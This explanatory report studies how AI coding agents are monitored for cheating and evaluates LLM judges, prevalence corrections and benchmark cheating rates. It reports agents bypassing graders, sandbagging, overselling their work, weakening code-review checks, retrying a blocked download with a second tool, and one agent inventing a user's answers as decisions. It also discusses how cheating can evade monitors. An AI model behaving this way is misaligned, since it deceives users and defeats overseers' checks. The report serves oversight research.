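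After removing those runs, Belenky and colleagues trained a small model on the rest. Given the agent's reasoning, it reached an AUC of 0.95 and caught 83% of cheating runs at a 5% false positive rate. A version trained only on task descriptions, tool calls and terminal output reached 0.76 and caught 23%. It recognised cheating best when agents had inspected the grader's files. The cheating runs it missed consisted mainly of file browsing that looked the same as legitimate work.

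Combining the two versions added little. In a sample of 500 runs, the version without reasoning caught seven cheating runs that the full version missed, but it also wrongly flagged 43 honest runs that the full version had cleared. The model was small and had little training, so a larger model might extract more from actions alone, as GPT-5.4 did in the original experiment.

### Why the two transcript tests disagree

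A transcript judge caught most of the cheating in *Terminal Wrench* and did worse than chance in BenchShield. A weaker judge is an unlikely explanation, because BenchShield used Claude Opus 5, a newer model than GPT-5.4. The design of the tests probably explains more:

- **Labels.** In Terminal Wrench, an LLM judge decided which runs counted as cheating, with some manual checks. A second LLM judge may agree with it partly because both notice the same features of a transcript. BenchShield's labels came from people who could also consult the grader's code and the record of the result. Those labels could depend on facts that the transcript judge never saw.
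- **Definitions.** Terminal Wrench's cheating runs all earned a reward. BenchShield also counted some failed attempts, which leave less obvious signs of success.
- **Prompted cheating.** Agents in Terminal Wrench knew from the start that they should look for a shortcut, and their reasoning often reflected it. Belenky and colleagues found that more than half of their detector's signal came from the first fifth of a run. In BenchShield's collection, the first attempt typically came after the halfway point.
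- **Comparison runs.** Terminal Wrench's honest runs came from successful agents that had never received the prompt to cheat. The monitoring test left out 1,216 runs in which agents received the prompt but solved the task legitimately. Those would have shown whether the judge was detecting cheating or merely the instruction to cheat.

The BenchShield sample was also small, so its 36% is not a reliable estimate of a transcript judge's usual accuracy. The 82% in Terminal Wrench is likely too high for agents that cheat without being told to and say nothing about it.

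*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison by giving the same judges examples from several datasets. It tested six language models as judges on 5,021 examples from six sources, two of which contained long runs with tool calls. For the four strongest models tested on every source, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on those two sources than on the others, and the share of cheating they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The sources also differed in their tasks, their labels and whether anyone had prompted the cheating, so the drop cannot be attributed to tool use alone.

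Their results also suggest that a judge doesn't always benefit from seeing an agent's reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered one model's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.95 but raised a smaller model's from 0.78 to 0.85. The extra text may have distracted or persuaded the smaller model. A company therefore has to test whether reasoning helps the particular judge it plans to use, with runs like those of its own agents.

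## How far error rates limit monitoring at scale

Once a company has tested a judge on runs like its own, it knows roughly how often the judge misses bad sessions and wrongly flags honest ones. The number of alarms and the share that are correct also depend on how common bad sessions are.

### Alarms from 10,000 sessions

If an agent cheats or misreports its work in 2% of 10,000 sessions, 200 sessions are bad and 9,800 are honest. The table compares two monitors that each wrongly flag 5% of honest sessions.

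| | Monitor that catches 82% | Monitor that catches 44% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 164 | 88 |
| False alarms | 490 | 490 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 25% | 15% |
| Bad sessions missed | 36 | 112 |
| Bad sessions among those not flagged | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The example is only illustrative, because its inputs come from different datasets. The error rates are GPT-5.4's in Terminal Wrench, with and without the agent's commentary. The 2% is close to the rates of severe misbehaviour that *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found in one collection of real coding sessions.

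False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 49 honest sessions for every bad one. The better monitor flags 82% of bad sessions and 5% of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a session is bad by 16.4, from 1:49 to about 1:3. At the same detection rate, the monitor's false-positive rate would have to fall to 1.7% for half of its alarms to be right, and to about 0.2% for nine in ten to be right.

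The flags are still useful for choosing which sessions to read. A reviewer who read only the 654 sessions flagged by the better monitor, 6.5% of the total, would find 82% of the bad ones.

Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more misbehaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found this trade-off in most of the LLM monitors it tested. It also trained a small model on 153,581 examples, using kinds of misbehaviour that were already known and easy to construct. The model improved mainly on similar misbehaviour, so a detection rate measured on one kind of cheating may not hold for another.

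### Estimating how common bad sessions are

Some companies care less about finding each bad session than about how common they are, for example when comparing two agents. The share of sessions that a monitor flags is a bad estimate. In the example it is 6.54%, more than three times the true figure, because it mixes correct and false flags:

flagged share = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

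Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With the better monitor, this is (6.54 − 5) ÷ (82 − 5) = 1.54 ÷ 77, or 2%, which is correct. But the company has to know both error rates to calculate this. The next table keeps the same 654 flags and changes only the error rates the company assumes.

| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
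|---|---|---|
| 82% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 72% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 92% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 82% | 4% | 3.3% |
| 82% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 82% | 7% | −0.6% |

A ten-point error in the detection rate barely changes the estimate, but a one-point error in the false-positive rate changes it by more than half, and a two-point error can produce an impossible negative value.

Few companies will know their monitor's false-positive rate precisely. If a monitor flags 50 of 1,000 honest test runs, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is about 3.8% to 6.5%. The estimated share of bad sessions could then be anywhere from zero to 3.5%. If people instead checked 1,000 randomly chosen sessions without a monitor and found 20 bad ones, the interval for that share would be 1.3% to 3.1%.

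The correction works much better for common behaviour. If 30% of sessions were bad, a one-percentage-point error in the false-positive rate would move the estimate by only about one percentage point.

### How well AI auditors do on labelled runs

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested whether language models could audit agents at scale. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident prompted the study. METR had spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence and warned that these models were often unreliable. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

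For labelled data, Hall and Thompson used METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks. Reviewers had checked 2,690 of these by hand and found 1,014 to be benign. The collection covers two main kinds of misbehaviour:

- **Reward hacking.** METR found 103 runs in which agents had bypassed or ignored a task's constraints without any prompt to do so.
- **Sandbagging.** This means deliberately performing below one's ability. Almost all the examples came from runs in which METR had told a model to do it. Another model then edited the reasoning to remove references to that instruction.

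METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 runs it presumed benign without a full review are mislabelled. A monitor that correctly flagged those runs would appear to raise false alarms. These errors could badly distort results at a false-positive rate of 5%, so METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed runs.

METR chose a 5% false alarm rate because that was about the most its staff could handle during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Hall and Thompson repeated the test a year later with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. The researchers kept METR's prompt so that the results would be comparable, and a different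 prompt might have avoided the refusals.

OpenTools' news summary *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives more exact figures. It reports that GPT-5 detected 98% of reward hacking, that detection of sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%, and that there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. GPT-5 was also the best monitor in METR's original test, so much of the rise from 87% to 98% may not come from better models. With only about 100 examples of reward hacking, the choice of runs can change the result by several percentage points.

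The ratio of false alarms to catches depends on the assumed share of bad sessions as well as on the auditors' accuracy. If the false-positive rate was 5%, 3,000 false alarms would imply 60,000 honest sessions, and 2,000 catches would imply that 3% to 4% of all sessions were bad. If only 2% were bad, the same auditors would raise 2.5 to 3 false alarms for every catch.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The correction above supports the second conclusion when the behaviour is common. If a behaviour occurred in only 2% of sessions, an auditor with a 5% false-positive rate would give a useful estimate only if the company knew the false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

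Auditors may also do worse in real use than on this collection. METR says that the prompted examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging may leave no sign in a transcript. But its monitors sometimes missed even obvious cases. One monitor gave the lowest suspicion score to a run in which the agent had interfered with how its program was timed.

### Misbehaviour in 8,600 real sessions

Zhang's study measures real use rather than artificial examples. Zhang works at Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for analysing agents' behaviour. The 8,600 sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

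An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5, looked for two kinds of behaviour. Both rubrics appear in full in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*:

- **Overselling** means giving the user a better impression of the work than the transcript supports. The judge checks the agent's claims one by one and excuses any that came with a specific caveat.
- **Monitor evasion** means weakening a check on the agent's work. The judge identifies a check that applies, such as a required review, then decides whether the agent weakened it and whether the user knowingly allowed that.

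The judge calls a case severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, for example if unreviewed code reached a live product.

The researchers ran draft rubrics on 100 randomly chosen sessions, checked some of the severe cases by hand, and compared the results with their own labels for a small set of transcripts. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict, and used the disagreements to revise the rubrics. Focusing on false alarms makes sense when the behaviour is rare, but it does less to reveal missed cases. Zhang doesn't give the judge's error rates, so nobody can apply the correction to its results.

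| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% of 4,788 | 5.7% of 3,627 |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% of 4,990 | 0.7% of 3,671 |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

In the study's opening summary, severe cases of each behaviour make up around 2% of 8,600 sessions, but that rate applies only to SWE-chat. Across both collections, the rate is about 1.1% for each behaviour.

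The judge flagged about four of Transluce's sessions for severe overselling. If it had wrongly called even 1% of honest sessions severe, it would have flagged about 36. Severe false alarms must therefore be rare in sessions like Transluce's, but they could be more common in SWE-chat, where users and their tasks differ.

Severe monitor evasion was also concentrated among a few people. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* attributes 41 cases, almost half of the SWE-chat total, to one user's sessions. That user's projects had explicit rules for code review, which gave agents more rules to break. Without those 41 sessions, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. Many other sessions required no review, so the agent had nothing to evade. The rate among sessions that required review would be higher, but the study doesn't report it.

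The rubric counts a misleading claim as overselling even if it concerned a side issue or the agent corrected it later, so the 34.7% figure is not the share of sessions that ended with the work undone. In one mild case, the agent listed a link on a web page as verified although it couldn't see the page. The claim may well have been true, because the agent had written the link into the code and put the new version online.

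In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview its user about a project and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all 16 calls returned a message saying the user had answered but did not include an answer. The agent invented a choice each time and saved these choices as the user's decisions. Counting completed calls would have made the interview look thorough.

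Omissions were harder for the judge to detect than false statements, because it had to search the whole transcript for something that wasn't there. For similar reasons, Zhang decided not to measure laziness, so the study gives no rate for agents that did less than they should have without saying so.

### When the agent's actions are missing from the log

Searching a log for something absent is even riskier when the log is incomplete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from code editors and command-line tools. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so the evidence partly overlaps with Zhang's.

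GPT-5.4 flagged 29,896 possible episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the conversation supported each one and rejected nearly half, leaving 16,118 (54%).

Of the 13,778 rejected records, 35.68% listed something as not done when the agent might have done it outside the chat log. That is about 4,900 records, or 16% of all those the model first proposed. Another 13% of the rejected records marked unfinished work as the agent's fault when it was unfinished only because the session had ended early.

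A judge could make the same mistake in the bug-fix job if the exported chat left out the call that ran the tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* tells its judge to treat a claim that tests passed as unsupported if the transcript contains no test run. That rule is sound only when the transcript includes every tool call.

The second pass appears to have worked well. Two experts reviewed 200 of the episodes it kept and judged 93% to be genuine. But the result depended heavily on the prompt. When Tang and colleagues removed the descriptions of common errors from the prompt, the share of episodes kept in a test rose from 56% to 74%. They checked 30 of the additional episodes and found 27 were false.

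To estimate how many episodes the method had missed, the experts rated its coverage of 30 sessions from 0 to 2. The average of 1.77 suggests good coverage, but it isn't a detection rate and can't be used in the correction.

The study's percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators:

| Finding | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreported the status of its work | 22.58% | The 16,118 episodes kept |
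| The episode cost only effort or trust | 90.50% | The 16,118 episodes kept |
| The conversation showed that the problem was resolved | 9.33% | The 16,118 episodes kept |
| The agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected | 91.49% | The 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution |

The first figure amounts to about 3,640 detected episodes of misreporting. Since one session can contain several, at most 17.7% of the sessions had any detected misreporting. The true rate could be higher, because the method finds only errors that a developer noticed and mentioned.

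The last figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the episodes. They looked for cases where a developer objected, which would usually exclude episodes where an agent caught its own mistake before anyone complained. So the figure can't show how often agents correct themselves.

Tang and colleagues also report that misreporting makes up a growing share of episodes. Problems of all kinds became less frequent, however, so misreporting could still have become less common. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages while misreporting rose from 20% to 25% of them, episodes of misreporting would fall from 20 to 15 per thousand messages. The rise in share was not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions separately. Part of it may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, in which misreporting is a larger share of the problems.

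### Exact counts that measure something else

Developers' reactions in conversations give some indication of whether the work went well, but many dashboards only count events. In *Precise Records, Unstable Meanings*, Bosch (2026) audited 12 weeks of records from one deployment of coding agents to see which conclusions the counts could support. Bosch works at Hermes Labs, which sells AI reliability services.

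The records included 41,495 transcript files, but the data did not establish that each file was a separate session. OverclaimBench showed that some coding tools store subagents' activity in separate records, so one job can produce several files.

Session length was just as uncertain, because a developer might have used an agent for an hour in the morning and come back to the same conversation in the evening. In 87 files, more than eight hours passed between the first and last events. When Bosch subtracted the longest gap in each file, only 41 still exceeded eight hours.

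A log called the claims ledger had 28,055 rows, which could be mistaken for a count of finished work. The system generated 27,938 of them automatically when it retrieved information. The other 117 were of several kinds and did not establish that any task was complete or any result correct.

The deployment also had an anomaly detector, which flagged 20,860 of the 31,904 turns it scored, or 65%. No one had independently labelled those turns, so Bosch treats the figure as a flag rate, not a failure rate. Under the prevalence correction, if the detector caught 90% of bad turns and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones, about 69% of turns would be bad. If it still caught 90% of bad turns but wrongly flagged 60% of good ones, about 18% would be bad.

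Bosch proposes that anyone who turns such a count into a claim should first document eight things:

- which program produced the record
- what one entry represents
- what the count is supposed to measure
- which population it covers
- which period it covers
- what the denominator is
- how anyone has validated the measure
- whether the result changes under other reasonable ways of treating the data

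The audit covers a single deployment, so it can't show how often companies make these mistakes. But the checks would apply to any dashboard. For example, a dashboard that counted successful test runs as completed jobs would count the bug-fix job three times if the agent ran the tests successfully three times.

An error rate that sounds low for one chunk or event can be far too high for a whole session. METR, for example, split long transcripts into chunks for its monitors to read. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest chunks, and a company investigates every run with at least one flagged chunk, the company will investigate about 18% of honest runs that are 20 chunks long, assuming that errors in different chunks are independent.

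### Security rules that fire on ordinary agent work

Companies that already run security software may hope to use its alerts to judge whether agents are behaving properly. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of data from June 2026 on agents running on Windows computers protected by Sophos software. Sophos sells the software's detection rules, so it has an interest in its conclusion that they were working as designed.

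Sophos counted hits on its rules by the number of different machines affected. Of the hits on rules that blocked an agent's action, 56.2% concerned access to stored passwords and other credentials, and 28.8% concerned running suspicious commands. Hits on rules that recorded activity without blocking it mostly concerned attempts to avoid detection (38.5%) or communication with outside servers (34.0%).

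These percentages are shares of the hits, not false-positive rates. They would be the same whether agents had triggered rules on a hundred machines or a million. To calculate a false-positive rate, Sophos would also have to report how many honest agent sessions triggered no rule.

The individual cases show why ordinary work can look like an attack. One common set of add-on skills for coding agents includes a browser-control tool that decrypted saved browser data, as a password thief would. In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows utility that attackers often misuse. When a rule blocked the download, Codex tried a second such utility, and another rule blocked that too.

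Sophos notes that switching methods after a failure used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script. Agents now routinely switch methods this way while trying to finish legitimate jobs. The alerts don't show whether Codex succeeded in installing Python.

An alert can correctly warn of risk even when the agent has no malicious intent. Sophos argues that some rules should keep blocking agents, because reading stored credentials is dangerous whoever does it. It has adjusted others, including a rule more than five years old that was written to catch disguised commands and began to fire on commands that agents had formatted in a similar way.

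A false-positive rate can therefore change because agents' behaviour has changed, even if nobody has altered the monitor. In the example of 10,000 sessions, suppose that new behaviour raised the rate from 5% to 6% while the share of bad sessions stayed at 2%. A company that still used 5% in the correction would conclude that the share of bad sessions had risen to 3.3%.

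## What telemetry shows that benchmark scores do not, and the reverse

When a monitor starts flagging more of a company's sessions, the company can't easily tell whether its agents have got worse, their tasks have changed or the monitor has become less accurate. A benchmark covers only the tasks its designers chose, but it avoids much of this confusion because every agent attempts the same tasks and the designers know what counts as a correct result.

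| | Benchmark | Deployment logs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fixed in advance | Whatever users ask for |
| Correct result | Known | Usually unknown |
| Conditions | Similar for every agent | Different users, settings and software versions |
| Consequences of failure | Few outside the test | Real |
| Coverage | Every run | Only the activity that someone recorded and kept |

If the bug-fix job were a benchmark task, a hidden test could try an empty password. In deployment, perhaps nobody would run that test, but the log would include details that a score leaves out, such as how long the agent took and which other files it changed.

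Reports from users are even less complete than logs. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 unverified incidents from public posts, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 43.4% of the incidents as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking, but these percentages do not measure how often either behaviour occurs across sessions.

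### When a model recognises a test

If a model remembers the answer to a benchmark task from its training data, its score rises without any gain in ability. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, keeps its test items private for this reason. Even with private items, a model may still infer from its surroundings that a program is grading it.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its benchmark cheating rate will understate how often it cheats in real work. A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of very long programming tasks, describes a run in which an agent planning to get round a rule wrote in its reasoning, "Thankfully, it's automated grading."

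Deployment logs are less exposed to both problems, because most real jobs have no published answer and no grader. But an agent may mistake a real job for a test and take risks with real data. It may also behave differently if it knows a monitor is reading its log.

A model may cheat at different rates in tests and at work because it recognises tests or because the tasks differ. A company could separate these explanations by turning a sample of finished jobs into test tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and running the same model on them. If the model behaved differently from how it did on the original jobs, the setting would be a more likely explanation than the tasks.

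### SWE-Marathon's audit of 1,300 runs

SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks, such as building a C compiler or a spreadsheet application, that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, for 1,300 runs in total. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are older than today's best. No combination passed more than 30% of its attempts.

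An LLM judge then read each run's full record, submitted files, and grader output. It gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1 based on what the agent's code and commands did, not what the agent claimed.

| Suspicion score | Meaning | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Honest work, or only minor anomalies | 1,121 (86.2%) |
| 0.3 to just under 0.85 | The agent tried a shortcut but did not submit one | 47 (3.6%) |
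| 0.85 or above | The agent submitted work designed to bypass the grader | 132 (10.2%) |

Agents therefore attempted a shortcut in 13.8% of runs. All 132 runs in the last row scored zero, so the pass rates include no cheating that the audit could identify.

GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 52 of its 200 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in one of 200. If a weaker grader had accepted every bypass, GPT-5.5's pass rate would have risen by 26 percentage points and Opus 4.7's by half a point. Since no combination scored above 30%, a change of that size could easily have reordered the models.

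The perfect record against known bypasses does not rule out undetected ones. A bypass that left no trace could have fooled both the grader and the judge, and the audit would have counted it as an honest pass. Desai and colleagues have not measured how often the judge misses cheating, and they treat their rates as lower bounds.

The audit also affects how to interpret the failures. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 200 runs and gets a zero in another 50 because it cheated. Its pass rate is 25%, but it passed 33% of the runs in which it didn't cheat. Neither figure cleanly measures ability, because an agent may cheat mainly on tasks it cannot do. One agent in SWE-Marathon cheated only after deciding that the honest approach was infeasible.

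A score of zero does not show why a run failed. In 526 failed runs on ten of the tasks, a language model attributed 219 failures to faulty code, 165 to running out of time, 81 to reward hacking, 40 to stopping too early and 21 to inadequate checking. One agent scored zero after stopping with 778 of 780 visible tests passing.

Logs can also show problems during a run, such as the identical tool calls that some agents made many times in a row. Claude Code's pass rate was 41.9% in runs with the least repetition and 3.2% in runs with the most, though hard tasks may cause both repetition and failure.

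The amount of text a model processed, measured in tokens, was a poor guide to success. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by tokens used, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. Low use could also be a sign of cheating, since attempts to cheat used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs at the same task.

### Why a cheating rate is not a capability score

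A benchmark score depends on how often an agent cheats, how well it does when it works honestly and how often the grader accepts its cheating:

score = (1 − c) × h + c × u

Here c is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, h is its pass rate in honest runs, and u is the share of cheating runs that the grader accepts. An agent that never cheats and passes 30% of the time scores 30% with any grader. An agent that cheats in a quarter of its runs and passes 20% of the rest scores 40% if the grader accepts every cheating run and 15% if it accepts none.

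The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model may appear to demonstrate an ability when it has only exploited the task. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relationship between a model's capability and its propensity to cheat. A company therefore can't infer one from the other.

Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, with cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how often it cheats.

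The tracker's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one example from Faisal, an agent was asked to free space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was still using. A test that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

Averaging over scenarios can also hide a concentrated risk. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs of every scenario. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would see the first model cheat far more often than the second.

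Cheating rates also vary between tests of the same model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives AISI's results from 475 cybersecurity runs per model. In SWE-Marathon, the difference between two of those models was much larger:

| Model | AISI's cybersecurity tests | Attempted shortcuts in SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 5.0% |

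The two tests used different tasks and definitions, and probably different detection methods. NIST, the US standards institute, has searched benchmark transcripts for cheating. It cautions that its figures reflect what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model.

An agent's rate of cheating can also depend on other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A benchmark that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate cheating in a company whose agents read one another's work. The company's logs could show cheating spreading from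 agent to agent, but only if they recorded which agents had seen which work.

### More activity than output

Many companies judge coding agents by how much activity they generate, and a common measure is the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

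Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, while the share that reverted earlier changes did not increase. He and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had inflated the count, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

These checks make simple gaming unlikely, but they don't show how valuable the extra code is. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A steady revert rate is weaker evidence of quality when fewer people are looking for faults. Acceptance can also be weak evidence. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by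 people with AI help were closed without explicit review.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. Early adopters were already more productive, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI.

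Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effects of AI further towards finished products. They matched each of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting service, with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent:

| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
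|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. An observer could report almost any size of gain by choosing a different row.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work, such as review, that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for this human effort. In a simplified version of their model with one stage of each kind and equal weights,

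output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

where all three quantities start at 1. If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%, and no further increase in code would add as much as another percentage point.

Release counts measure only supply. More new applications appeared in several online stores, but total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra applications may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations and don't cover software that companies write for internal use.

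### When a benchmark and the logs disagree

Suppose a company compares two bug-fixing agents, A and B. On a benchmark, A fixes 70% of the bugs and B fixes 60%. In the company's logs, developers accept 58% of A's fixes and 75% of B's. The invented figures below show how both results could be accurate.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, easy bugs | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Benchmark, hard bugs | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
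| **Benchmark, all bugs** | **70%** | **60%** |
| Deployment, easy bugs | 180 of 200 | 680 of 800 |
| Deployment, hard bugs | 400 of 800 | 70 of 200 |
| **Deployment, all bugs** | **58%** | **75%** |

Agent A does better on easy bugs and on hard ones, in both settings. Developers gave it most of the hard bugs, perhaps because they trusted it more, so it looks worse overall in the logs. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Transluce, which studied real coding sessions, likewise warns against comparing models across sessions.

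If the logs recorded difficulty, the company could compare the agents on bugs of similar difficulty. They usually don't, so the surest remedy is to assign new bugs to the agents at random. Each agent would then get about the same mix of easy and hard bugs, and the expected acceptance rates would be 70% for A and 60% for B. The trial would have to be fairly large, because even with 200 bugs per agent, the 95% interval for A's lead would run from about 1 to 19 percentage points.

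Suppose instead that B still leads after random assignment, with developers accepting 720 of its 1,000 fixes and 660 of A's. The mix of bugs can no longer explain the difference, but B's fixes may look better than they are. The company could follow the accepted fixes for two months and count how many its developers have to revert or repair. If the count is 150 for B and 40 for A, then 570 of B's fixes have lasted and 620 of A's, and A is ahead again.

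Some faulty fixes will last only because nobody has noticed the fault. To estimate how many, the company could ask experienced developers to check a random sample of the surviving fixes against the original requests. The reviewers shouldn't know which agent wrote each fix or see the agent's report, since a confidently worded report might sway them. If they judge 90% of A's sample and 80% of B's to be sound, the company would estimate that A made 558 sound fixes and B made 456.

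All three kinds of data might instead favour B. In that case, the company should check whether the benchmark's bugs resemble its own, and audit A's benchmark runs for cheating. If 25 of A's 50 passes on hard bugs were cheats, A's score would fall from 70% to 57.5%, below B's 60%.
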